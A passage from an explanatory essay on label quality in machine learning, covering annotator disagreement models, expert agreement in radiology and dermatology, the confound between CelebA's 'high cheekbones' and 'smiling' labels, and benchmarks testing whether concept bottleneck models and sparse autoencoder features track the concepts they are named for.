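Besides asking the same annotators twice, researchers can look at which pictures annotators disagree about. Careless mistakes can occur on any picture, while disagreements over unclear cases concentrate on the same few pictures. People who mean different things by a word disagree in a predictable way. Suppose Carla calls a shoe "open" if it shows the toes, and Dev calls it "open" if it has no back. After seeing how they label a few shoes, anyone could guess that they will disagree about shoes with only one of these features.

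Annotators who use different cut-offs, as Anna and Ben do for receding hairlines, disagree in a different pattern from Carla and Dev. Anna ticks every face that Ben ticks, plus some more, whereas Carla and Dev each tick shoes that the other leaves blank.

### Shades of meaning

Kovashka and Grauman (2015), in *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, searched Mechanical Turk workers' votes for "shades" of an attribute, meaning interpretations that a group of people shares. They chose twelve words that seemed likely to have several shades, seven for photographs of shoes (such as "open", "ornate" and "brown") and five for photographs of places (such as "cluttered" and "rustic").

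Every worker labelling a word saw the same dictionary definition and no example pictures. For "open", the definition was "having interspersed gaps, spaces, or intervals". Each worker labelled 50 random pictures for a word, and an average of about 195 workers labelled each word. Kovashka and Grauman dropped anyone who answered repeated questions inconsistently, which should have removed the most careless workers.

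To group the workers, they gave each worker and each picture a list of 50 numbers. A computer chose the numbers so that multiplying a worker's list by a picture's list, entry by entry, and adding up the results came close to the worker's label for that picture (1 for "present", 0 for "absent"). With only two numbers per list, a shoe with an open toe and a closed back might be (1, 0). Carla, who looks at toes, would be (1, 0) and Dev, who looks at backs, would be (0, 1), so the result for this shoe is 1 for Carla and 0 for Dev. The computer used only the workers' labels and had no information about toes or backs. A standard clustering method then put workers with similar lists into the same group, usually producing five to ten groups per word.

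Kovashka and Grauman trained a classifier for each group of workers and tested how well it predicted individual members' labels. They compared these group classifiers with a single classifier for everyone, trained on majority votes, and with classifiers adapted to each worker.

| Attribute | One model for everyone | One model per group | One model per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 66.5% | 74.6% | 71.6% |
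| Ornate | 56.4% | 62.8% | 61.1% |
| Modern | 51.2% | 57.3% | 56.2% |
| Pointy | 74.0% | 76.3% | 74.8% |
| Brown | 69.5% | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| Rustic | 66.7% | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 64.9% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

The accuracies are low partly because the classifiers used the simple image features of the time, such as colour histograms. A modern network would probably raise all of them. But when two people label the same shoe differently, no single model can match both labels.

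The gains alone do not prove that the groups mean different things. Generous workers and strict workers would also be easier to predict separately, even if they agreed about what "ornate" means. Finding several groups is not evidence either, because the procedure considered only 2 to 15 groups and so could not have shown that a word had a single meaning.

The workers' explanations are better evidence. Kovashka and Grauman asked workers to explain their labels for a few pictures, and did not use these explanations in the clustering. One worker said a boot with a camouflage print was not ornate because nobody had added anything to it. Another called a rubber boot ornate because of its flower print. One worker called a large hall an "open area" because it had so much room, while another said it was not one because it had walls. When there were more than two groups, workers in the same group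 gave more similar reasons than workers grouped by how the pictures they had ticked looked.

The dictionary definitions did not prevent these disagreements. Both boot-labellers read a definition of "ornate" that includes "decorated with complex patterns", but this does not settle whether a print counts as decoration. Kovashka and Grauman picked all twelve words because they seemed ambiguous, yet the gain was under two points for four of them, so a single model may lose little for most attributes.

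### Estimating who is right

A majority vote treats all annotators as equally good. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to weight annotators when nobody knows the right answers. In their example, several doctors take the same patient's history and write down different things. The method estimates each person's error rates from the votes, uses those rates to estimate the right answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

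Suppose Clara, Felix and Nina each label 1,000 photographs for whether the person is wearing a hat.

| Clara | Felix and Nina | Photographs | Majority vote | Final probability of a hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both yes | 147 | Present | 98% |
| Yes | One yes, one no | 96 | Present | 75% |
| Yes | Both no | 57 | Absent | 16% |
| No | Both yes | 43 | Present | 37% |
| No | One yes, one no | 224 | Absent | 4% |
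| No | Both no | 433 | Absent | 0.2% |

1. Start from the majority vote, which finds hats in 286 photographs and none in 714.
2. Compare each annotator with it. Clara ticked 243 of the 286 hats (85%) and 57 of the 714 others (8%). Felix and Nina each ticked 238 of the hats (83%) and 112 of the others (16%).
3. Use these rates to reconsider every photograph. Take the 43 where Clara said "no" and the other two said "yes". The votes fit a hat with weight 0.286 × 0.15 × 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.030, and no hat with weight 0.714 × 0.92 × 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.016. The probability of a hat is therefore about 65%.
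4. Return to step 2, now counting each of those photographs as 65% of a hat, and so on for the other rows.

The 65% drops to 57% on the second round and 53% on the third, and eventually settles at 37%. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure". The final estimates are that a quarter of the photographs show a hat, that Clara is right 90% of the time, and that Felix and Nina are right 80% of the time. The method therefore labels those 43 photographs against the majority vote.

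The weights depend on the kind of mistakes an annotator makes as well as the number. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that an annotator who says "yes" too readily can still be very informative, because her "no" is strong evidence. An annotator who answers at random has no influence on the result. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to crowd workers who chose dictionary senses for 45 words, with up to 25 workers per sentence. It gave high certainty for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the crowd's labels cost less than half as much as the trained annotators'. This favours the crowd, but the method calculates certainty by assuming that its model of the annotators is correct.

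Under that description, every photograph has one true answer, and given that answer, annotators make their mistakes independently. Neither assumption holds when annotators mean different things by the same word. Imagine 1,000 shoes in which open toes and open backs are each present half the time, independently of each other. Of ten annotators, six judge "open" by the toe and four by the back, all without error. The method treats the toe judgments as the truth, with complete certainty about every shoe, and rates the six annotators who made them as perfectly accurate. The other four match this truth half the time, as random guesses would, so the method gives their answers no weight.

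### Testing for a shared answer key

Anthropologists have the same problem when they ask people about their culture and get conflicting answers. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory to check whether people share a set of answers before estimating what those answers are.

The theory makes three assumptions. Everyone's answers come from the same answer key, people answer independently, and each person has one level of competence, *D*, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any question. A person who doesn't know guesses. For yes-or-no questions, two people with competences *D*₁ and *D*₂ should then give the same answer with probability

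*D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂) / 2

If two people's competences are 0.8 and 0.5, they should match on 70% of questions. The product of their competences, *D*₁*D*₂, equals twice the matching rate minus one. Each pair of people gives one such equation, and three people are enough to estimate everyone's competence without knowing any correct answers. Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who took a 40-question general-knowledge test. The estimated competences correlated 0.93 with the students' real scores.

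The estimates make sense only if one number per person explains the whole pattern of agreement. The check is to put the corrected matching rates for all pairs into a square table and compute its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement one underlying pattern accounts for, and the first corresponds to the strongest pattern. If the people share one answer key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and nobody should have a negative competence. For the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

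For the ten people labelling shoes, the corrected matching rate is 1 within each camp and 0 between the camps. The first two eigenvalues are 6 and 4, so no single pattern dominates. If all ten had judged by the toe and each had known the answer 80% of the time, the first eigenvalue would have been about 6.4 and the second close to zero. The votes therefore fail the consensus test, even though they produce complete certainty in Dawid and Skene's method. Dawid and Skene assume that the label is coherent and estimate how accurately each person applies it, while Romney and colleagues check whether the votes contradict that assumption.

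Romney and colleagues' fieldwork data include one case of each kind. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, and 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they need "hot" or "cold" remedies. For contagion, the first pattern explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. For hot and cold, the figures were 23% and 20%, and eleven people had negative values. They then looked for a shared answer key among the other twelve and found none. They concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases need which remedy, although "hot" and "cold" are familiar words and everyone could answer.

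Annotators can fail the test because they split into two camps or because they are generally confused, and a failure does not show which. They can also pass by sharing a mistake. Most of the 41 students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, so the method recorded that as the correct answer. Annotators who all tick "high cheekbones" when they see a smile would pass just as easily.

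When an attribute is rare, random labels can look like a strong consensus. If ten people each tick "bald" for a random 3% of photographs, any two of them will agree about 94% of the time. The formula assumes that people guess "yes" and "no" equally often, so it corrects this only to 0.88. Romney and colleagues recommend comparing the result with one based on covariance, which is about zero when people tick at random. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers an alternative to comparing eigenvalues.

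Both methods need several identifiable people to label the same pictures, so nobody can apply them to the released labels of CelebA or CUB-200-2011.

### How radiologists graded the knees

Experts might avoid much of this problem, since they learn their terms from the same textbooks. Radiologists made all the labels for the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used, but some labels were checked much more than others.

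Two radiologists graded the overall severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 4. A third also graded it if one of them had chosen 0 or 1 and the other 2 or more, or if they disagreed about the direction of change since an earlier visit. If the third grade matched neither of the first two, all three met and agreed on a grade. For smaller disagreements, the more senior reader's grade stood. Two radiologists also graded joint space narrowing, but a third resolved their differences only when they disagreed about the direction of change. The third therefore didn't review a knee that one radiologist graded 1 and the other graded 2 at every visit because one consistently used a stricter cut-off.

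Koh and colleagues report that a single radiologist judged all the other findings. These are eight of the ten concepts in their model, and they record bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) at four places each. With only one reader, there is no disagreement to measure, and so no way to tell whether a label is a mistake or reflects the radiologist's own definition of the term.

The readers assessed these findings only in patients who had a severity grade of at least 2 in one knee at some visit. For the many other patients, Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers in setting the findings to zero. A label of "bone spur: 0" can therefore mean that a radiologist looked and found no spur, or that nobody looked because neither knee had reached grade 2. The assumption is reasonable for most healthy knees, but it builds a link between the concepts and the diagnosis into the labels. Among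 the unassessed patients, a network that recognises a healthy-looking knee will match all eight concept labels without detecting any of the concepts.

### How well skin specialists agree

Dermatologists have tested their agreement on concepts much more thoroughly. In dermoscopy, they examine skin through a lighted magnifier and can use a seven-point checklist to score moles for signs of melanoma, such as irregular streaks. One dataset for concept models, derm7pt, has labels for these seven criteria on 1,011 images.

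Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues (2003), in *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, had 40 experienced dermoscopists judge 108 lesions over the internet. They calculated agreement on the criteria from 85 of the lesions, and the experts judged 20 lesions a second time. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, measured agreement among five observers on 200 images. The table gives kappa for the seven criteria in the 2003 study and for the closest matching features in the 2022 study.

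| Criterion | Between 40 experts, 2003 | Same expert twice, 2003 | Between five observers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Atypical blood vessels | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Irregular blotches | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Regression structures | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

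Agreement on every criterion is well below 0.67, the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. The experts agreed with themselves more than with one another, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences in what they mean by a criterion or where they set the cut-off, rather than from slips. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table, because it comes from only 20 lesions and individual experts' consistency with themselves ranged from almost none to perfect.

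The experts agreed more about the diagnosis than about the reasons for it. Kappa was 0.55 when they judged the overall pattern of a lesion to decide whether it was a melanoma, and 0.47 when they used the checklist. A concept bottleneck model's explanation of a melanoma diagnosis would therefore rely on properties that are less reliable than the diagnosis.

Although single judgements of these criteria are noisy, they do reflect something real in the skin. Surgeons had removed all 108 lesions for examination under a microscope, so Argenziano and colleagues could compare each judgement with the true diagnosis. The experts reported an atypical pigment network in 77% of readings of melanomas and 27% of readings of other lesions. When they diagnosed from the overall pattern, the average expert caught 84% of the melanomas, and the majority decision of the 40 experts was correct for every melanoma.

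Annotators appear to agree much more often in *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for concept models of skin disease in general. One dermatologist marked 48 descriptors, such as "plaque" and "scale", on 3,230 photographs from one collection and 656 from another. Two other dermatologists independently labelled 956 of the photographs and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time.

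The 94% figure is not corrected for chance, and most of the descriptors are absent from most photographs. A sample of 323 photographs had 1,082 ticks, a little over three per photograph out of a possible 48. If the 94% counts blanks as well as ticks, a form with no ticks would score about 93%, and kappa, pooled over all 48 descriptors, would be about 0.54. Two dermatologists who each tick three or four descriptors would typically have only about two in common.

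Daneshjou and colleagues also report that a dermatologist agreed with 97.6% of the ticks. The dermatologist saw the existing labels and marked the ones that seemed right, which makes agreement easier to reach than labelling from scratch would.

Independent relabelling can also miss a mistake that experts share. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared SkinCon's labels on light and dark skin among patients with the same disease. The odds of a label for erythema (reddened skin) were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If the dermatologist marked erythema in 60% of light-skinned patients with some disease, this ratio would mean they marked it in about 20% of dark-skinned patients with that disease. The odds on dark skin were 6.2 times as high for hyperpigmentation (darkened patches) and 4.5 times as high for hypopigmentation (lightened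 patches). Two descriptors that don't depend on colour, "papule" and "scale", showed no clear difference.

Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so Li and colleagues think the dermatologist probably overlooked some of it. The differences in pigmentation may be partly real, because inflammation leaves dark patches more often on darker skin. Li and colleagues tried to confirm the omissions with a second set of descriptions by other dermatologists, but only 109 images were suitable and the result was inconclusive. Those dermatologists also worked from the same photographs, so they could have missed the same signs.

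### What training and definitions change

Training can help people reach the right diagnosis. In an experiment described in dermoscopedia's *Seven Point Checklist*, 16 physicians with no dermoscopy experience judged 20 lesions before and after an online course. They became significantly better at recognising melanoma with three methods but did not improve with the seven-point checklist, which had caught more melanomas than the other methods even before the course. However, the experiment measured diagnoses, and physicians can get better at those while still disagreeing about what counts as an irregular streak.

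Written definitions are not enough to make annotators agree. Argenziano and colleagues refined their definitions after the 2003 study, using participants' comments, but agreement in 2022 was much the same for most criteria. The comparison is imperfect because two of the five later observers had under five years' experience. But Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues also tested some newer features that they consider well defined, and kappa was only 0.23 for prominent skin markings and 0.18 for blue-black pigmentation.

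The wording of the definitions suggests one reason. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas*, a study with 106 dermatologists, defines an atypical network partly by "increased variability in the color, thickness, and spacing" of its lines. Dermatologists therefore know which features to look at, which should prevent the kind of misunderstanding that arises when some annotators judge the toes and others judge the back. But the definition sets no threshold for too much variability, so each reader still needs a personal cut-off.

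A numerical cut-off works only if annotators can measure the property. In dermatology, a plaque is a raised area more than 1 cm across and less than 1 cm high, and anything higher is a nodule. A doctor in the clinic can measure width and height with a ruler, but someone labelling a photograph with no scale has to estimate them, and a photograph taken from directly above hardly shows height.

When neither training nor definitions make experts agree, averaging their answers still reduces noise. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five experts' votes on a blue-whitish veil would have a reliability of about 0.71, compared with 0.33 for one expert's vote. The average would estimate how often such experts see a veil, but it wouldn't establish whether the veil is there.

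Averaging labels does not correct the error when experts all miss the same sign. For erythema, Li and colleagues recommend guidelines that describe how it looks on dark skin, where it is often violet or dusky instead of red. This should help annotators who miss it because they are looking for red. If the photograph does not show the inflammation, someone has to examine the patient.

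## Do different attribute labels measure different things?

If annotators tick "high cheekbones" mainly when they see a smile, the units for those two labels in a concept layer measure nearly the same thing. People who read a layer of forty units as forty separate facts about a face would then be counting much the same fact twice. Detecting this overlap requires the discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for. Whether a correlation between two labels is too high depends on how closely the attributes go together in reality, so Campbell and Fiske compared several correlations in a table they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

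### Two attributes, two sources of labels

The smallest useful table has two attributes and two ways of measuring each. For example, the attributes could be "high cheekbones" and "smiling", and the first measurement of each could be CelebA's label. The second could come from a hypothetical 3D scan of each celebrity's face, made at the moment of the photograph, which software would use to measure the cheekbones and how far the corners of the mouth were raised.

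| | CelebA: cheekbones | CelebA: smiling | Scan: cheekbones | Scan: smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: cheekbones | (0.86) | | | |
| CelebA: smiling | 0.68 | (0.92) | | |
| Scan: cheekbones | ? | ? | (0.98) | |
| Scan: smiling | ? | ? | ? | (0.98) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The scanner's are invented, and CelebA's come from the duplicate photographs that Wu and colleagues found. The 0.68 comes from Park and He, who calculated the correlations among 39 of CelebA's attributes over all 202,599 images and got 0.683 for this pair.

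Here are two invented ways to fill in the rest.

| Correlation between | If the labels measure different things | If "high cheekbones" mostly records smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Cheekbone label and scanned cheekbones | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Smiling label and scanned smile | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Cheekbone label and scanned smile | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Smiling label and scanned cheekbones | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Scanned cheekbones and scanned smile | 0.81 | 0.05 |

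In the middle column, the labels correlate because celebrities with high cheekbones do smile more in their photographs. Each label still agrees best with the scan of its own attribute, which is the pattern Campbell and Fiske wanted. In the right-hand column, the cheekbone label agrees far better with scanned smiles than with scanned cheekbones, so it is misnamed.

Both columns fit the published correlation of 0.68, and both have the same 0.73 correlation between the cheekbone label and scanned smiles. A high correlation between two labels therefore can't show on its own that they measure the same thing. The figures that would decide between the columns require an independent measurement of the bone.

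Wu and colleagues could make a version of this table with people in place of the scanner, because their two annotators judged both attributes on the same 1,000 faces. But they published only the number of disagreements for each attribute, not how each annotator's cheekbone answers related to smiling. Terhörst and colleagues' checks can't supply these correlations either, because they drew a new random sample of photographs for each attribute.

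### Cheekbones and smiles in CelebA

Dataset Ninja counts 97,668 CelebA images labelled "smiling" and 92,188 labelled "high cheekbones". Together with their correlation of 0.683, these counts imply that about 81% of smiling faces have the cheekbone label, compared with 13% of other faces. A unit that copied the "smiling" label would match 84% of the "high cheekbones" labels, while one that always output "absent" would match 54%. The main network in *Exploring Correlations in Multiple Facial Attributes through Graph Attention Network* (2018), trained to recognise all forty attributes, matched 88%, so its concept accuracy for cheekbones was only four points higher than copying the "smiling" label would achieve.

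Noise in the labels lowers the correlation between them. Correcting for this raises the correlation between the cheekbone and smiling labels from 0.683 to 0.76. The correction assumes that errors in the two labels are independent, which is doubtful if one person filled in both. Since 0.76 is still well below 1, noise alone doesn't explain why the two labels differ, and something about the face other than smiling also affects the cheekbone label. The same correction raises the correlation between "double chin" and "chubby" from 0.53 to 0.69.

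Two labels can also correlate strongly because the attributes themselves often occur together. The highest correlation that Park and He found, 0.80, is between "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick". This doesn't suggest that either label is a mistake, because people who wear heavy makeup usually wear lipstick too. Perhaps high cheekbones and smiles also go together in photographs, for instance because celebrities with prominent cheekbones get photographed at happier events.

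Liu and Guo found that the cheekbone label for the same celebrity varies from one photograph to the next almost as much as "smiling" does, although that explanation predicts it should stay the same. They also ran classifiers trained on CelebA over videos of 1,000 people from another dataset, COX. In an average video, the classifiers' answer about cheekbones in 9% to 12% of the frames contradicted their answer in the rest, while their answer about eyeglasses hardly ever changed. Head movements and lighting may account for some of these contradictions, but changes in bone structure cannot.

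A better version of the innocent explanation is that smiling pushes up the cheeks, so the cheekbones really do look higher. *Exploring Correlations in Multiple Facial Attributes through Graph Attention Network* suggests something similar, that a person who smiles is more likely to be seen as having high cheekbones, which may have introduced noise into the labels. If so, the label fairly describes how the cheeks look in one photograph but is a poor description of the person's bone structure, which is what most people would take "high cheekbones: 0.94" to mean.

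Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, tested whether classifiers trained on CelebA respond to the same parts of a face. They used a network that compresses a face into a list of numbers and can turn the list back into a picture. By adjusting the numbers, they edited each face until the score from one classifier, such as "smiling", fell by about 0.6. They then gave the edited picture to the other classifiers and calculated

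relative change = change in the other classifier's score / change in the first classifier's score

A value of 1 means that the two scores fall together, and 0 means that the edit does not change the other score. "Smiling" and "high cheekbones" were among the pairs with a large positive value, which Cohen and colleagues consider intuitive. That makes sense if the "high cheekbones" score reflects how the cheeks look, but if it reflected bone structure, the edit should not have changed it.

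Their results also show that the correlation between two labels can be a poor guide to whether their classifiers respond to the same edits. "Male" and "big nose" correlate strongly in CelebA, yet edits that changed one score had little effect on the other. The labels "pointy nose" and "smiling" hardly correlate, but their classifiers responded to the same edits.

*Beyond Identity* (2020) reports that "smiling" and "high cheekbones" also belong to one correlated group in Labeled Faces in the Wild, along with makeup and jewellery. This adds little evidence, because automatic classifiers produced those labels and may have learned the same habit from the people who labelled their training data.

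People do not all seem to judge "high cheekbones" by looking for a smile. Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about "smiling" on 141 of the 1,000 faces, but about "high cheekbones" on 512. If both had judged cheekbones by the smile, they should have disagreed about equally often on the two labels, so at least one of them must have used another criterion. The connection with smiling probably comes from how the labelling company's staff worked, rather than from how people in general understand the phrase.

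There is good evidence that CelebA's "high cheekbones" label partly records smiles, or how smiles change the cheeks. How much it also records bone structure is unknown. One simple check would be whether each celebrity's cheekbone label is consistent across photographs labelled "not smiling". If it were, the label would contain useful information about bone structure once expression is held fixed.

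### One list per species

Researchers can look for a face with high cheekbones and no smile, but the class-level bird labels that most concept bottleneck models use give them no comparable test case. Every blue jay, for example, has the same 112 labels, so every combination of labels in the test photographs also appears in the training photographs.

A layer could therefore recognise the species and recite its list. If it recognised every species, it would score 100% on every concept without having learned what a crown or a belly is. It could do very well even with frequent mistakes, because similar species share most of their labels. Suppose it names 76% of the birds correctly, and the species it wrongly names share 87% of their labels with the right one. Its concept accuracy would be

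0.76 + 0.24 × 0.87 = 0.97

which is about what Koh and colleagues reported for a model that named 76% of the birds correctly. The 87% is invented, so this doesn't show that their model recited lists. It shows that a concept accuracy of 97% is compatible with doing so.

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) report in *SUB* that the original workers' answers about individual photographs matched the majority list for the species 82.5% of the time. A concept bottleneck model trained on the lists matched them 96.7% of the time. Some of that gap is carelessness by the workers, but some of it must come from photographs in which the belly is hidden or the bird is a brown female.

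The gap is wider for attributes that the list marks as present. For 17 of these attributes, the worker's answer agreed with the list in only 57.5% of the photographs.

### Blue jays with yellow crowns

Separating a concept from its species requires images of birds with attributes their species doesn't have. SUB contains 38,400 synthetic photographs of birds from 33 species in the bird dataset, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. It has 50 images for each of 768 combinations of species and new attribute.

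Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when asked for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues avoided this by generating two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the generator predicts what to remove from the noise. Where the predictions for the two pictures were similar, the program used their average for both, and elsewhere each picture kept its own prediction. The program linked the two pictures less closely as they took shape, then discarded the picture of the other bird.

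Bader and colleagues then had a visual question-answering model identify the new attribute in 500 pictures, and kept the 50 with the highest confidence scores. People checked 40 pictures per attribute, and the researchers dropped any attribute that failed more than a tenth of these checks. Finally, volunteers asked to pick the altered attribute from a list chose the intended one 94% of the time.

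The table shows how often several models reported the new attribute, how often they correctly left out the old one, and their concept accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Model | New attribute reported | Old attribute left out | Ordinary concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, independent training, class-level labels | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training, class-level labels | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
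| Concept bottleneck, independent training, instance-level labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| A separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100% | 79.4% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The independent model in the top row reported the old attribute in 48% of the pictures and the new one in 41%. Given a picture of a blue jay with a yellow crown, such a model is somewhat more likely to report a blue crown, which it has learned to associate with blue jays, than a yellow one. This tendency doesn't show in its score of 96.7% on ordinary photographs.

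Both columns for the altered birds matter. The separate networks correctly left out the old attribute every time, but only because they almost never reported anything.

Bader and colleagues stress that every concept model found the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is too harsh because "absent" labels greatly outnumber "present" ones in training, so a model that guessed "present" only as often as it appears in the training labels would find the new attribute far less than half the time. Comparing the models with people is fairer, and the models still do badly.

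Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from a bird's apparent species. The results fit this well but don't prove it. A layer that detected only species should never predict a yellow crown for the altered blue jay, but this one sometimes did. It may have responded partly to the crown, or it may have classified the bird as another species whose list includes a yellow crown. The pictures are also synthetic, and a network trained on real photographs may be less accurate on them. Bader and colleagues reduced this problem by using only species that an ordinary bird classifier recognised in 20 out of 20 generated pictures.

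Training on instance-level labels reduced how often the model predicted the old attribute, from 48% of pictures to 26%, but the model also detected the new attribute less often. Noise in those labels may be one reason.

Bader and colleagues also tested six vision-language models of the CLIP type, which score how well a phrase fits a picture and need no bird labels. The models chose among all the options for one body part, where guessing would be right 9.3% of the time. The best model, EVA-CLIP, chose the new attribute for 46.8% of the pictures, compared with 92.4% for people. All six models chose the old attribute for 18% to 27% of the pictures, two or three times as often as guessing would. The tendency to choose a familiar species' old attribute is therefore not limited to networks trained on species lists.

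The concept layers' misses aren't inevitable. InternVL-2.5, the 2024 question-answering model that filtered the pictures, kept only those in which it recognised the new attribute. Its success on this selected set doesn't measure how well it does in general, but it does show that the model could often recognise what the concept layers missed.

### Features that nobody named in advance

The same question arises when researchers find concepts inside a model instead of training it to have them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds another model's internal numbers from a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features have no names, so researchers often name each one after the label it matches best. This has the same problem, because a feature for "seagull" will also match "grey wings" very well.

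Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built synCUB to test whether such matches are real. It has 2,933 pairs of pictures, covering 43 attributes. Each pair is a real photograph and a copy in which an image editor changed one attribute, for example a solid breast to a spotted one, but kept the bird, its pose and the background. SUB has no such pairs, because each of its pictures is a new bird.

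Klotz and colleagues first used the ordinary bird photographs to match up to three features to each attribute, and counted the attribute as detected if any of its features was active. They then compared the two pictures in each synCUB pair. Their alignment score, TAPAScore, is

(change in detection of the added attribute) − (change in detection of the removed attribute)

averaged over all pairs. Suppose the features for "spotted" are active in 10 of 100 original pictures and 60 of the edited ones, a change of +0.5. The features for "solid" go from 70 to 40, a change of −0.3. The score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. Perfect detection would give 2, and features that ignore the edits would give 0.

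Trained autoencoders scored clearly above zero, while untrained ones and random numbers scored close to zero. By contrast, two existing measures of interpretability barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones on the bird data.

Across all the autoencoders, a better match with the labels tended to go with a better alignment score. For TopK, a common design, however, the match kept improving as Klotz and colleagues enlarged the list of features to 2,048, but the alignment score peaked early and then fell sharply. With more features to choose from, it is easier to find some that correlate with an attribute in ordinary photographs without responding to it. In a second dataset, where the editor removed whole objects such as cars and umbrellas from street scenes and other photographs, a better match with the labels hardly predicted a better alignment score.

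TAPAScore measures whether the right features respond but does not penalise responses from the wrong ones, and discriminant validity requires both. In a separate check, Klotz and colleagues found that features matched to unedited attributes stayed stable. They also estimate that up to a tenth of the synCUB pairs that passed their automatic filter may contain faulty edits. Because they choose features by matching them to the bird labels, a bad label can make a good feature look useless.

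### Looking at the right part of the picture

Another way to test a concept is to see which part of the image it depends on. Covering a bird's bill should change the value of "orange bill", but covering its tail should not. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) tested early concept bottleneck models this way and found that the concept predictions did not depend on meaningful parts of the input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) found that changes to irrelevant parts often altered the predictions. Bader and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that concept models rely on the wrong visual cues, and their own 2025 results suggest that the problem persists in later models.

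Class-level labels encourage this, because they require an answer about the belly even when the photograph doesn't show it.

Region tests can expose a unit that uses the wrong part of the picture, but they can't separate two attributes of the same part. Smiles and cheekbones occupy much the same area of the face, so a "high cheekbones" unit could pass a region test while responding only to smiles. Telling the two attributes apart requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

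### When correlated concepts do no harm

A developer might reply that none of this matters if the final answer is right, and that a model that ignores correlations between attributes discards real information. *Exploring Correlations in Multiple Facial Attributes through Graph Attention Network* supports this. Letting the network combine information across attributes raised its average accuracy on CelebA from 90.73% to 91.43%. Accuracy fell to 90.13% when the network could use only links chosen by human judgment, between attributes of the same part of the face. That version had no link between "smiling" and "high cheekbones".

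The reply is correct for a system that only has to predict labels or answers, is used on pictures like those it trained on, and has no one reading its individual concepts. An app that names birds from holiday photographs works just as well if its "blue crown" unit really means "probably a blue jay". Such a unit would even be good enough for a digital field guide, which describes the species rather than the bird in the picture.

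Classifiers can fail when the usual combinations of attributes change. Cohen and colleagues tested classifiers on a set of bird pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water and land birds against land. On pictures chosen to break this link, the ordinary classifier scored 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained to also do well on the unusual combinations scored 0.92 and responded less to edits of the background.

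The reply also fails whenever someone wants to use one concept without another. Suppose an employer wants a hiring model to ignore whether applicants smile, and deletes its "smiling" unit. If the model still has a unit that reproduces CelebA's "high cheekbones" labels, it keeps most of the information about smiling, under a name the employer wouldn't think to delete. The model might match the employer's records as accurately as before, and it would still give applicants lower scores for not smiling in their photographs.

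## What does a layer learn from faulty labels?

Reidsma and Carletta's simulation showed that a network can partly average out random mistakes in its labels but learns to repeat consistent ones. Wu and colleagues studied real mistakes by correcting CelebA's "mouth slightly open" labels and training the same networks on the original and corrected labels.

### One attribute, relabelled

Their audit had found that about 21% of the "absent" labels for this attribute were wrong, but under 2% of the "present" labels. Before correcting them, the researchers wrote the definition that CelebA lacks. For example, a mouth counts as slightly open if there is a straw or cigarette between the lips, even if the lips touch everywhere else. They also added a third answer for mouths that the photograph doesn't show. The relabelling then went as follows:

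1. The researchers labelled the roughly 20,000 test photographs by hand.
2. They trained several classifiers, each on a different random subset of these photographs.
3. The classifiers labelled the remaining photographs, and the researchers grouped these by how many classifiers agreed.
4. Where agreement was high, the researchers checked a sample by hand. If they estimated that fewer than 5% of a group's labels were wrong, they accepted the whole group.
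5. They labelled small groups with low agreement by hand and sent larger ones through another round.

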